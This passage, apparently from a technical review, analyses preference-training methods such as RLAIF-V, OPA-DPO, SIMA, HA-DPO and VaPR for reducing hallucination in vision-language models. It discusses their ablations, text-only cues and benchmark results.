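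Adding pairs from HA-DPO or RLHF-V, in which the two answers have different authors, to the RLAIF-V data reduced hallucination further, so the model must have learned something from them that it did not learn from its own samples.

### A classifier that filters whole questions

In RLAIF-V, the preferred answer only has to contain fewer errors than the rejected one. If one sample has two hallucinations and another has three, DPO makes the one with two hallucinations more probable. Yu, Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the preferred answer to have no hallucinations.

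A classifier fine-tuned from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, judges whether an answer contains any hallucination. Its training data was 8,400 answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B, labelled by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is a language model that can't take images, so it was given a list of the objects in each picture and a reference answer to the question. The classifier matched DeepSeek-V3's labels on 90 percent of held-out answers.

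In the on-policy round, the model being trained generated five answers to each question. The classifier used the image, the question and the reference answer to estimate the probability that each sampled answer contained a hallucination. A question produced a preference pair only if at least one sample scored below 50 percent and at least one scored 50 percent or higher. The sample with the lowest probability became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer.

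The filter removed nearly half the data and improved the results. Without it, the response-level score on Object HalBench was 19.00 instead of 13.67, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 65 percent instead of 34. That rate was 50 percent at the start of the round, so the unfiltered pairs made the model worse. DPO has to reward a hallucinated answer when all five samples contain hallucinations. If all five are accurate, the classifier still ranks them, but with no errors to tell them apart, its ranking may reflect length or phrasing.

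But the filter also discards the model's most persistent errors, which most need correction. If a model wrongly answers "six planes" in 90 percent of its samples for a picture, all five samples will be wrong 59 percent of the time, and the question will produce no pair. If the error appears in 98 percent of samples, this happens 90 percent of the time.

The classifier may also introduce text-only cues. Yu, Xu and colleagues note that the reference answer makes accurate judgements possible from text alone. A sample could then score well by resembling the reference, or badly by mentioning something true that neither the reference nor the object list includes. The second error would penalize long answers. The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 stated that references may be incomplete and that it should encourage detailed analysis, which works against that penalty. But they also counted uninformative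 answers as free of hallucination, so an answer could always pass by including little information. Without a test of the classifier on answers matched for accuracy, the direction of any length bias is unclear.

### Replacing the preferred samples with reference answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which they replaced the preferred samples with the datasets' reference answers and kept the questions, rejected answers and standard DPO loss the same. They used a LLaVA-1.5-7B model that had already completed one round of training on reference answers.

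| Preferred answers | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, object level | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this round | 48.67 | 14.55 | 2.53 | 50% |
| Own samples | 13.67 | 3.45 | 2.86 | 34% |
| Reference answers | 24.33 | 7.20 | 2.40 | 48% |

The gap between the two kinds of preferred answers is 32 of the 300 descriptions in Object HalBench and about 13 of the 96 answers in MMHal-Bench. With reference answers, the model became much better at describing images but barely improved at answering MMHal-Bench's open-ended questions.

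This is good evidence that developers should prefer the model's own samples when they can identify accurate ones. It is weaker evidence about why those samples work better, because the swap changed the style, length and probability of the preferred answers together. It may also have changed their accuracy, though any difference there would probably favour the reference answers.

In a similar comparison, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested SIMA, which has the model choose between two of its own answers. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 17,000 questions from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data. The prompt included the reference answer and told the model to judge the accuracy of objects, relations and attributes. As a baseline, they ran DPO with the reference answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected. The response-level CHAIR score fell from 50.8 to 47.3 with this baseline and to 40.9 with SIMA.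 The MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.04 to 2.00 with the baseline and rose to 2.30 with SIMA.

LLaVA had already trained on these reference answers, so they should have been more probable under the model than text it had never seen. If low probability were the whole problem, the baseline should have done fairly well. Its weak result and the success of OmniLMM's pairs on other models both suggest that the difference in authorship matters too. However, errors in the reference answers could also explain the baseline's weak result.

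### Fine-tuning on corrections before DPO

Sampling both answers from the model being trained limits the preferred answer to what the model can already write. Yang and colleagues' OPA-DPO method uses corrections from outside the model and trains the model to assign them high probability before DPO begins.

First, an answer is sampled from the model. GPT-4V receives this answer, the image, the question and a reference answer, scores each sentence for hallucination, and rewrites the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible. The model is then trained with supervised fine-tuning for two epochs on the reference and corrected answers. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point and the reference model for four epochs of DPO, in which the reference and corrected answers are preferred and the original sample is rejected.

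Yang and colleagues used only 4,800 questions for OPA-DPO, compared with 16,000 for RLAIF-V. But they took those questions from the RLAIF-V dataset and used its preferred answers as their reference answers. OPA-DPO therefore builds on the sampling and scoring that produced RLAIF-V, and comparing the question counts understates how much work went into OPA-DPO's data.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. "DPO only" means OPA-DPO's training loss without the supervised step.

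| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0 |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0 |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0 |

Fine-tuning and DPO each removed about a third of the hallucinated responses on AMBER when used alone. If their effects had multiplied, using both would have lowered the hallucination rate to 15.1 percent. The rate fell to 11.6 percent, so fine-tuning seems to have made DPO somewhat more effective, as the method's rationale predicts. The effect is larger for the 13-billion-parameter model, which reached 12.8 percent against an expected 18.5. But on Object HalBench the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than multiplication would predict, with 13.0 against an expected 11.6. Most of the combined improvement therefore matches what the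 two steps would achieve independently, and doing them in sequence adds a smaller, less consistent gain.

Fine-tuning reduced hallucination and slightly increased coverage, the share of real objects that the model mentioned. DPO lowered coverage by about four points, with or without fine-tuning first, so some of DPO's contribution came from the model saying less.

Fine-tuning changes how probable the corrections are but not their wording, so a text-only reward model would separate them from the original answers as easily as before. The cue in these pairs should be fairly weak because GPT-4V makes small edits. However, in an example that Yang and colleagues publish, GPT-4V also added a sentence about Christmas decorations that the model had missed. If it did this often, the corrected answers would tend to be longer. Pairs that contrast a reference answer with the model's own sample are more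 vulnerable to this shortcut, since neither text is an edit of the other.

OPA-DPO's loss also includes a term, adapted from MDPO, that compares the same answer under the intact image and a copy with 30 percent of the pixels masked. Removing this term worsened the 7-billion-parameter model's object-level CHAIR score on AMBER from 2.2 to 5.1. The model had already been fine-tuned on the corrections, so making them probable was not enough to produce the full improvement.

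Without the extra term, the share of AMBER responses that fell into repetition rose from 0.6 to 15.7 percent, and runaway answers could distort the score. AMBER's hallucination rate rose less, from 11.6 to 15.4 percent, and the response-level score on Object HalBench went from 13.00 to 14.67, which is five more descriptions out of 300. The term clearly helps, but some of its benefit may come from preventing repetition, so these results don't establish that the model stopped using the image without it.

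The loss also weights sentences by GPT-4V's hallucination scores to concentrate training on the errors, but the published weights increase as hallucination decreases, from 1.0 for a totally hallucinated sentence to 2.5 for one with none. Removing these weights and similar ones in the image term raised the AMBER hallucination rate only from 11.6 to 12.6 percent.

### Samples that are too alike

Two answers sampled from the same model can be so similar that training on them changes the model very little. If they are identical, their implicit rewards are always equal, so the gradients cancel and the pair's loss stays at 0.693 throughout training. The two answers were identical in a fifth of SIMA's pairs.

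The duplicates also make SIMA's reward accuracy of about 50 percent look worse than it is. A pair of identical answers can never count as correct if the preferred answer must have a strictly higher reward. If the duplicates all counted as failures, the model ranked about 62 percent of the other pairs correctly, which is still low. Either the model learned little from the pairs, or its own labels were too inconsistent to fit.

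SIMA still lowered CHAIR by about ten points, so low reward accuracy doesn't mean that training had no effect. But some of that drop may come from shorter descriptions, which would improve CHAIR on their own. In both example descriptions that Wang, Chen and colleagues print, the trained model wrote less than the original one, though two examples prove little. The paper's results on Mementos, a benchmark of image sequences, offer a partial check because its F1 score reflects missed objects as well as invented ones. For objects, F1 rose from 39.3 to 46.1 percent.

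A harder problem arises when the two answers differ but share the same hallucination. This is Yang and colleagues' main objection to RLAIF-V. If both answers mention six planes where there are four, the comparison contains no information about the number of planes, and DPO may reinforce the error along with whatever made one answer better. A model that makes the mistake 90 percent of the time will make it in both of two samples 81 percent of the time. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a correct one, but slowly when the error is very common. If the model never writes "four", the correction has to come from outside the model.

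Developers could make samples more varied by raising the decoding temperature, which makes the model choose improbable tokens more often. This preserves the symmetry between samples if the same temperature is used for all of them. But a higher temperature also produces stranger mistakes, and making rare mistakes less likely does less to improve the answers that users normally see.

### Fewer false objects, more missed ones

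Training on a model's own samples sharply reduces hallucination in descriptions but has mixed results on questions about the image. Yang and colleagues tested several trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial set of POPE. The version trained with RLAIF-V was less accurate than the original model (81.6 percent against 84.9), but its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, was higher (95.0 percent against 89.1).

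Half of POPE's questions name an object that is present, so these figures also imply how often the models said yes to each kind of question:

| Model | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80% | 10% |
| With RLAIF-V | 67% | 4% |
| With OPA-DPO | 68% | 3% |

Both methods made the model less likely to answer yes, so it made fewer false claims but missed more real objects. The measure $d'$ from signal detection theory is a standard way to separate this tendency from the ability to tell present objects from absent ones. It compares the rates of yes answers for present and absent objects on the scale of a normal distribution. It rises only from 2.1 to 2.2 with RLAIF-V and to 2.3 with OPA-DPO. On these questions, the methods mostly raised the amount of evidence the model needed to answer yes and only slightly improved its ability to tell the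 two apart.

We would expect this shift if training partly taught the model which objects it tends to invent. A model that has learned to report forks less readily will write better captions but miss some real forks. The shift could also occur if the model learned more about images in the ordinary way and also came to require stronger evidence before reporting an object, and POPE can't distinguish between these explanations.

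NaturalBench is a better test of whether a model uses the image, because it pairs each question with images that require different answers. Wadhawan and colleagues report scores of 12.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 12.9 with RLAIF-V and 12.6 with SIMA. Neither method made a meaningful difference, although RLAIF-V had removed four-fifths of the hallucinated descriptions on Object HalBench.

The size and direction of the effect on direct questions evidently depend on the test. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that RLAIF-V raised accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 73.5 to 76.8 percent and slightly improved the score on MMStar, a general vision benchmark. Still, the improvement on questions is much smaller than the one on descriptions, so a lower hallucination rate does not imply an equal gain in reading the picture.

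### Online reinforcement learning

DPO on sampled pairs starts on-policy, but the pairs drift off-policy as the model changes. Drawing new samples between rounds, as RLAIF-V does, reduces the drift, and online training reduces it further by drawing them continually. In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues compared offline and online methods for vision-language models and found that combining the two helped in some settings.

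The usual algorithm for online reinforcement learning from preferences is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates an answer, a reward model scores it, and the update makes answers with above-average scores more probable. Yang and colleagues point out that PPO avoids DPO's difficulty with improbable preferred answers, because every answer comes from the current policy. PPO also never trains the policy on a pair of answers from different sources, so a text-only cue can affect the policy only through the reward model.

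That is a serious exception, because developers train reward models on the same kinds of preference pairs. A reward model that learned to recognize style from a dataset with two authors will also favor that style when it scores the policy's own samples. Sampling from the policy then does not remove the cue, because those samples vary in length and phrasing, and training can reinforce the variations that score best.

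A small bias in the reward can have a large effect because the best policy weights answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If a reward model adds 0.01 for every extra word, regardless of accuracy, an answer that is 50 words longer gains 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy then multiplies that answer's probability relative to the shorter one by $e^5$, or about 148. DPO's gradient weight shrinks once a cue has produced a large margin, while PPO keeps favoring longer answers until the KL penalty balances the reward for length.

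The reward model can also become less reliable as training proceeds. Text-only cues learned on one preference dataset often fail on another, and as the policy's score improves, its answers move steadily away from those the reward model was trained on. Developers can collect new labels as the policy changes, but if the labels come from a judge with the same preference for length, the new reward model will learn that preference too.

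Online sampling doesn't guarantee less hallucination. Yang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of the model that Sun and colleagues trained with PPO. Its hallucination rate was 46.6 percent on AMBER, against 34.7 for the LLaVA-1.5 baseline, and 71 percent on MMHal-Bench, against 61. Its coverage was 1.6 points higher. A reward model that favoured fuller answers could produce this pattern, but so could other faults in the reward model or the training.

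Such cues have less influence when the reward comes from checking the answer directly. In the geometry problems that Ye and colleagues used, a well-written wrong answer gets no reward. A photograph has no single correct description, so a person or model must judge each one, and any preference the judge has for certain kinds of text can affect what the policy learns.

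## Pairs that differ only in the error

Two answers sampled from one model can still differ in many ways besides accuracy, and any of those differences may affect which one the judge prefers. A more direct way to remove text-only cues is to create one answer from the other, changing only the words needed to add or correct an error. The model then has little besides the error to learn from.

Wadhawan and colleagues illustrate this with the picture of the planes, where the preferred answer is "There are four planes visible in the image." They give three possible rejected answers:

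| Rejected answer | Difference besides the number |
|---|---|
| "There are six planes visible in the image" | None |
| Seven planes, plus a remark about their white trails | Length |
| "Five planes can be seen in the image." | Sentence structure |

In the minimal-edit pair, both answers begin with "There are", so those words cancel in the DPO loss. Let $\delta(w \mid c)$ be the change in the log probability of words $w$ after the text $c$ since training began, and let $s$ be the shared ending, "planes visible in the image". The reward margin is then

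$$M = \beta\,\big[\delta(\text{four} \mid c) - \delta(\text{six} \mid c) + \delta(s \mid c, \text{four}) - \delta(s \mid c, \text{six})\big].$$

The last two terms should nearly cancel, because the ending follows almost the same text in both answers. The model therefore has to lower the loss mainly by changing the probabilities it gives the two numbers. It could still do so without using the picture, by learning that "four" is right more often than "six", but a preference for long answers or a certain phrasing would not help.

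### Correcting only the wrong segments

Yu and colleagues used human annotators to build pairs of this kind for RLHF-V. The annotators corrected an average of 2.65 segments per answer, and the answers averaged 64 words. About 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 17 percent numbers. The rest concerned attributes, actions and other details.

Most words in such a pair are the same in both answers, and standard DPO gives them the same weight as the corrections. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced each answer's log probability with a weighted average over its tokens:

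$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, the two $n$ terms count the tokens of each kind, and $\gamma$ is 5. If 8 of an answer's 64 tokens are in corrected segments, this value of $\gamma$ raises their share of the total weight from 12.5 to about 42 percent.

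Yu and colleagues divide by $N$ so that longer answers don't get higher scores. The division also keeps a small change of style from shrinking the gradient much. In the earlier example, a style change of about 0.15 nats per token in each answer added up to a difference of 30 nats over 100 tokens and reduced the gradient weight to 0.047. With the weighted average, the difference is only 0.3 nats, and the gradient weight is 0.46 at the $\beta$ of 0.5 used for RLHF-V.

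The ablation only weakly supports the weighting. The table shows the percentage of responses that human judges found to contain a hallucination. VQAv2 is a dataset of short-answer questions about images, and Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on it.

| Training | Yu and colleagues' 146-question test | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 58.3 |
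| Full method, but with standard DPO | 57.5 | 54.2 |
| Full method | 55.5 | 52.1 |

The weighting improved the results by three responses on the first test and two on the second. It reduced errors about positions but increased errors about numbers. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 accounted for half of the total improvement on the first test and more than half on the second, so the corrected pairs contributed less than a comparison with Muffin would suggest.

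The corrected pairs still seem to have been efficient. The model trained on 200 of them hallucinated about as often as one trained on more than ten times as many ranked pairs from Sun and colleagues. But the two datasets differed in more than the kind of feedback, because the corrected pairs started from Muffin's own answers and the ranked pairs came from another project.

Yu and colleagues also examined whether models infer objects from the setting, such as a person from a street. They took ten common objects in each of four kinds of scene and compared how often models hallucinated them there and across the whole benchmark. The average rate rose from 21.8 percent across the benchmark to 31.0 percent in these scenes for LLaVA-1.5, and from 3.9 to 5.6 percent for RLHF-V. The increase is far smaller for RLHF-V in percentage points, and Yu and colleagues credit the corrections with teaching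 the model where reasonable generalization ends. In proportion, however, both rates rose by a little over 40 percent.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

HA-DPO matches the style of the two answers but not their wording. GPT-4 corrected each description, then wrote three new versions of both the original and the correction, under instructions to add no information and change no detail. Zhao and colleagues obtained 6,000 descriptions of each kind from 2,000 images and added about 10,000 pairs in question-and-answer form.

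Using one writer for both sides of a pair removes the difference in authorship, but the two sides can still read differently. In the paper's example, a picture of skiers, the first rewrite of the hallucinated description has 83 words and the first rewrite of the corrected one has 38. All three hallucinated versions end with a sentence about the picture's atmosphere of excitement, and none of the corrected versions do. A model could learn to reject such endings without using the picture. This is a single example, and the average length difference across the dataset is much smaller.

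Some of the difference arose in the correction step. The annotations of the picture didn't mention the sky or the trees, so GPT-4 marked both as hallucinations and the corrected description left them out. Zhao and colleagues checked about 250 of the sentence judgements GPT-4 made this way and found that 88 percent were right. They raised this to 96 percent for their benchmark by adding facts by hand, but they don't describe doing so for the training data. If GPT-4 often marks real scenery as an error, preferred answers will tend to mention less of it.

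Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of style matching by training MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, with and without it. They measured the share of distinct two-word sequences in the model's descriptions, which falls when the model repeats itself. Before this training, the model scored 91.7 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$, it scored 83.5 percent after training with style matching and 23.9 percent after training without it. At $\beta = 1$, where the loss penalizes departures from the reference model more strongly, the scores were 89.1 percent with style matching and 85.3 percent without it.

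Matching the styles therefore kept training from collapsing into repetition. The ablation doesn't include results on hallucination or image use, so it isn't evidence that style matching made the model rely more on the image. The rewriting also changed how probable the answers were under MiniGPT-4, so the collapse might have come from the mismatch in probability, the authorship cue, or both.

The full method reduced the share of hallucinated sentences by only 2 to 3 percentage points in each of three models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, the share fell from 36.7 to 34.0 percent.

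### How VaPR inserts an error

To build VaPR's 30,000 preference pairs, Wadhawan and colleagues took the preferred answers from LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning data and had GPT-4o insert an error into each one. They gave GPT-4o the question and the answer but not the image, reasoning that language models understand text more reliably than vision-language models understand images. Generating the data cost about $300.

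They first removed examples that didn't suit this kind of editing, such as text-only tasks, multiple-choice questions and questions about text in the image. They then used keywords to sort the remaining 270,000 or so into ten categories, including colour, size, counting, spatial reasoning and captioning. A question containing "how many", for example, went into counting, while one with keywords from several categories went into a mixed category.

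Each category has its own prompt. The counting prompt tells GPT-4o to change only the counts, keep the new ones realistic and make the result "linguistically very similar" to the original. More general prompts had often led to irrelevant changes, extra words or a different style. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers selected equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for GPT-4o to reverse, so each word appears equally often among the rejected answers.

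Language models tend to reuse the same replacements. If GPT-4o changed most numbers to "six", the model being trained could learn to reject "six". Wadhawan and colleagues therefore kept a penalty list of the colours and counts that GPT-4o had used most as replacements, and told it to avoid them. In the paper's worked examples, the list holds up to ten colours and changes after every ten edits. If GPT-4o uses a listed colour, it gets one more attempt, after which the example goes back into the pool.

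For captions, GPT-4o first lists the details it could change, such as the colour of an aircraft or the height of the buildings. The program then picks between half and three-quarters of them at random, and GPT-4o alters each one. The two captions in a pair therefore usually differ in several claims, although the rest of the text stays largely the same. Another penalty list keeps GPT-4o from always changing the same kind of detail.

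Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked 500 pairs against their images. They judged whether the rejected answer was really wrong or too similar to the preferred one, and accepted 97 percent of the pairs. They were instructed to judge only content, not length or wording. The check therefore supports the labels, but it doesn't test whether someone could pick the right answer without the image.

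In one published pair, the edit fails because the rejected answer is still right about what was asked. The question is about the weather, and GPT-4o only changed "pouring rain" to "light drizzle", so both answers say it is rainy.

### What VaPR improved

Wadhawan and colleagues trained models from three families with DPO and tested them on ten benchmarks. The average relative gain was 6.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0 percent for Qwen2-VL and 1.5 percent for the newer Qwen2.5-VL, where moving from 10 to 11 counts as 10 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, about two-thirds of the gain came from three benchmarks on which GPT-4 scores free-form answers. A change in writing style could also raise those scores.

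The table gives results for that model on one of those benchmarks, LLaVA-in-the-wild, and on two with fixed answers.

| Training | Examples | NaturalBench | POPE | LLaVA-in-the-wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | – | 12.7 | 85.9 | 64.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on VaPR | 30,000 | 12.2 | 83.1 | 64.0 |
| DPO on pairs made with SIMA's method | 10,000 | 12.9 | 85.2 | 68.5 |
| DPO on POVID | 17,000 | 13.2 | 85.9 | 67.2 |
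| DPO on part of VaPR | 10,000 | 14.0 | 85.2 | 74.4 |
| DPO on all of VaPR | 30,000 | 14.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model slightly worse, which is unsurprising because LLaVA had already been trained on the reference answers. The improvement under DPO must therefore come from contrasting the reference answers with the edited versions. The first 3,000 pairs produced half of the total gain on NaturalBench, raising the score to 13.6.

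The comparison with POVID is the most useful because Wadhawan and colleagues used the same settings and number of training steps for both datasets. With fewer pairs, VaPR scored 0.8 to 2.1 points higher on NaturalBench in all four models they compared. Both datasets use an outside model to insert errors into LLaVA's instruction data, so this suggests that how the errors are inserted matters. But the datasets also have different mixes of questions, and many of VaPR's resemble those in NaturalBench.

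Part of the gain on NaturalBench may come from a weaker bias toward answering yes. The benchmark groups two questions with two images, and a model gets credit for a group only if all four answers are right. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time when the correct answer is yes and 40 percent when it is no. If errors are independent and each group has two yes and two no answers, the model gets 13 percent of groups right. Answering yes less readily could bring both rates to about 70 percent and the group score to about 24 percent, with no change in $d'$, the model's ability to tell the two cases apart. The models trained on VaPR did answer yes less often on NaturalBench, and often became biased toward no. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception, but a shift in bias could also explain it and would fit the slight drop on POPE.

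Counting tests give more direct evidence about errors like the wrong number of planes. On CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial judgement, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's counting accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.2 percent, while the 13-billion-parameter version's barely changed, from 58.8 to 58.9 percent. On relative distance, the larger model's accuracy rose by almost 4 points and the smaller model's fell by 2. These visual skills therefore improved in some cases, but not consistently across models.

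### What the training curves suggest

In the same comparison, reward accuracy reached 1 quickly on POVID but rose gradually on VaPR. Both runs had the same number of steps and POVID is larger, so the model saw each POVID pair fewer times. This makes memorization a less likely cause of the difference than a text-only shortcut.

But the curves alone don't prove that the model took a shortcut. Wadhawan and colleagues found that POVID's rejected answers were much less probable under the untrained model than VaPR's, while the preferred answers were about equally probable. DPO measures changes from the reference model, so this gap doesn't give POVID a larger margin at the start. However, log probabilities change faster for improbable tokens, and POVID's larger edits contain more words whose probabilities can change. So the margin could grow quickly even if the model learned no general rule about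 style.

A gradual rise in reward accuracy isn't necessarily a good sign either. Accuracy also stayed low on SIMA's near-identical pairs, where there was little to learn. VaPR's accuracy could rise slowly because the visual errors are hard to detect, because small edits move the margin slowly, or because a few labels are wrong. Measuring the image part of the margin on held-out pairs would separate these explanations better than measuring how fast accuracy rises.

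### Errors that text can give away

POVID also contains edited reference answers, but Li and colleagues found that 99.5 percent of its held-out pairs could be decided from the text alone. So editing an answer doesn't guarantee that deciding the pair will require the image. VaPR's edits are much smaller, but Wadhawan and colleagues don't report testing a model trained on its pairs without images.

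Length is at most a weak cue in VaPR, because in most pairs the answers differ by an average of only about one token. In the 21 percent of pairs where the preferred answer is longer, the average difference is ten tokens, so when one answer is much longer, it is probably the preferred one.

Plausibility is a bigger concern. A similar problem arose in benchmarks that test whether vision-language models understand how objects, attributes and relations combine. These benchmarks show a model an image and ask it to choose between a correct caption and a similar but false one. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that rules for replacing or rearranging words had produced false captions such as "The grass is eating the horse," which anyone could reject without seeing the image.

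Two models that read only text, one trained to judge plausibility and the other grammar, were tested on ten existing benchmark tasks. On nine of them, one of these text-only models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images to text. The false captions were meant as a strict test of vision, since many differed from the true ones by only a word or two.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement in three stages. First, ChatGPT wrote false captions under instructions to keep them fluent and logical. Next, people removed any that were true of the image. The third stage was necessary because ChatGPT's captions could still be less plausible than the originals. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the false caption's plausibility and grammar scores from the true caption's. They then dropped pairs until each combination of the two differences was as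 common as the same combination with the signs reversed. After that, neither score could identify the true caption better than chance, although other textual cues might remain.

VaPR's construction resembles the first two stages, in that GPT-4o makes realistic edits and people check a sample of them against the images, but it has no equivalent of the third. That stage is at least as important for training data as for a benchmark. The blind models solved benchmarks they had never trained on, whereas DPO trains directly on GPT-4o's edits and can learn any patterns in them.

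In several of the pairs that Wadhawan and colleagues publish, the rejected answer is easy to guess without the image. One question is how many road signs are in the picture, and the rejected answer is that there are none, but people rarely ask how many when there are none. Another rejected answer changes a bear's two cubs to six, which is an unusually large litter. In an edited caption, people are "standing in the distance from the yellow plane", an awkward phrase that a grammar model might detect.

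Other pairs would fool a reader who couldn't see the image. In one, the question is where the toilet is, and the true answer is in a field in the woods, while the false one is in a bathroom. Pairs like this reward a model for using the picture. The published examples don't show which kind is more common.

The penalty list can prevent one text-only cue while strengthening another. Let $p(a)$ be the share of reference answers that give the value $a$, such as a colour, and let $q(b \mid a)$ be the probability that the editor replaces it with $b$. Without other clues, text can't decide between $a$ and $b$ only if each is right equally often in the pairs that contrast them:

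$$p(a)\,q(b \mid a) = p(b)\,q(a \mid b).$$

Suppose 40 percent of the couches in the data are black and 2 percent are orange. If the editor picks all replacement colours equally often, black is correct in 95 percent of the pairs that contrast black with orange. If it picks replacements in proportion to how common they are, the share falls to 62 percent. A penalty list pushes the editor towards colours it has rarely used, so rare colours may end up mostly on the rejected side. In two of VaPR's published examples, GPT-4o changes black couches to orange ones and a white living room to turquoise.

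The choice of editing model also matters. Wadhawan and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen3-32B, an open language model that sometimes changed one detail but left others that depended on it. When GPT-4o changed a bathroom to a kitchen, it also changed the bathtub to an oven. A kitchen that still had a bathtub would look wrong to anyone reading the text. These inconsistencies were worst in captions and reasoning questions, so the researchers left those out. Models trained on the remaining 8,000 pairs reached 99 percent of the performance of models trained on 10,000 pairs edited by GPT-4o.

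### Errors the trained model wouldn't make

Like POVID's errors, the errors that GPT-4o inserts for VaPR may be ones the trained model rarely makes. If LLaVA usually answers "five" when an image shows four planes, training on a pair that contrasts "four" with "six" corrects the mistake only if it raises the probability of "four" above that of "five".

VaPR's rejected answers are more probable under LLaVA than POVID's, but their errors may not be closer to ones LLaVA would make. Most words in a VaPR pair are the same in both answers, so a rejected answer can be probable as a whole even if its wrong word is not. To test whether LLaVA would make the error, researchers would have to measure the probability of "six" at the point where it appears, or count how often LLaVA outputs "six" when asked about the picture.

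For cases where good reference answers are scarce, Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that the trained model write the preferred answers and a language model insert the errors. A method such as RLAIF-V would select the preferred answers. These answers would then be on-policy, but the errors would still come from the language model. A further step would be to ask the trained model the question several times and insert one of its own wrong answers.

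However, using the model's own errors would bring back a text-only cue, because objects that LLaVA often invents, such as forks, would appear mostly in rejected answers. The training set would also need pairs in which the image contains a fork and the rejected answer leaves it out.

### When both answers become less probable

Making the two answers nearly identical also creates a problem for DPO, which can widen the margin between them while making both less probable. Suppose training raises the log-probability of "four" by 1 nat and lowers that of "six" by 1 nat, but also lowers that of the words after the number by 2 nats in both answers. The preferred answer has lost 1 nat and the rejected one 3, so the margin has grown and the pair counts as correct in reward accuracy. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and finds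 that pairs of similar answers tend to cause it. In experiments that trained language models to refuse unsafe requests, probability sometimes moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning. The paper identifies the pairs responsible by comparing the model's internal representations of the two answers, and removing the most similar pairs by this measure could prevent the failure.

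That remedy conflicts with the purpose of minimal-edit pairs, because the similarity that removes text-only cues could also mark a pair for removal. The experiments did not involve images, and VaPR's benchmark gains suggest that any displacement there was not severe. But Wadhawan and colleagues' training curves show reward accuracy, which would be the same whether the preferred answers became more or less probable. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmless if LLaVA becomes more likely to say that there are four aircraft, but training has made the answer worse if it becomes more likely to say that there are five planes.

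## Reweighting and balancing pairs that text alone can decide

Developers often have to work with a preference dataset whose answers they can't rewrite or sample again. They can still change how much each pair counts, or correct the loss for a known cue. If they can find more images, they can also show the same two answers with a second image that reverses the label, which makes every text-only cue useless on those pairs.

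### Weighting pairs by what a text-only copy can decide

Li and colleagues designed their remedy for reward models. They start with two identical copies of a model. The main copy trains on the full preference pairs, and the text-only copy trains on the same pairs without the images. At each step, both copies score the two answers in a pair, which gives two Bradley-Terry losses, $L_{\text{multi}}$ and $L_{\text{text}}$. The algorithm then multiplies the main copy's loss on that pair by

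$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{multi}} + L_{\text{text}}}.$$

The method treats $w$ as a constant when computing gradients, so the main copy can't lower its loss by changing the weight. Developers discard the text-only copy after training, so the reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

In the earlier pair about the colour of a bus, the rejected answer has an extra clause that the text-only copy has learned to penalize. In another pair, the answers are "There are four planes" and "There are six planes", and the text-only copy can't tell which is preferred. The table shows the weights at two stages of training. The percentages are the probability that each copy gives to the correct ranking.

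| Pair | Text-only copy | Main copy | $L_{\text{text}}$ | $L_{\text{multi}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, early | 95% | 70% | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.13 |
| Planes, early | 50% | 70% | 0.693 | 0.357 | 0.66 |
| Bus, late | 95% | 95% | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.50 |
| Planes, late | 50% | 95% | 0.693 | 0.051 | 0.93 |

Early on, the planes pair counts about five times as much as the bus pair. Once the main copy has caught up on the bus pair, the ratio drops below two. The weighting therefore works mainly by slowing the main copy while the text-only copy is ahead of it. Li and colleagues' analysis gives the same range for fully trained copies. They estimate the weight as $1/(2-\rho)$. Reading the text leaves some uncertainty about the label, and $\rho$ is the share of it that the image removes. The weight ranges from 0.5 when the image adds nothing to 1 when it settles the label.

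Including the main copy's loss in the formula partly protects against wrong labels. If the picture plainly contradicts the label of the planes pair, the main copy might give that label a probability of 10 percent, and the weight falls to 0.23. But the weight would also fall for a correctly labelled pair if the main copy gave the correct label a low probability.

The weights also work only if the text-only copy has not memorized the pairs. Li and colleagues made only one pass over the data, so the copy had not trained on a pair before weighting it. Over several passes it could memorize the planes pair too, and the weights would no longer separate pairs with a cue from pairs without one.

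### Results for reward models

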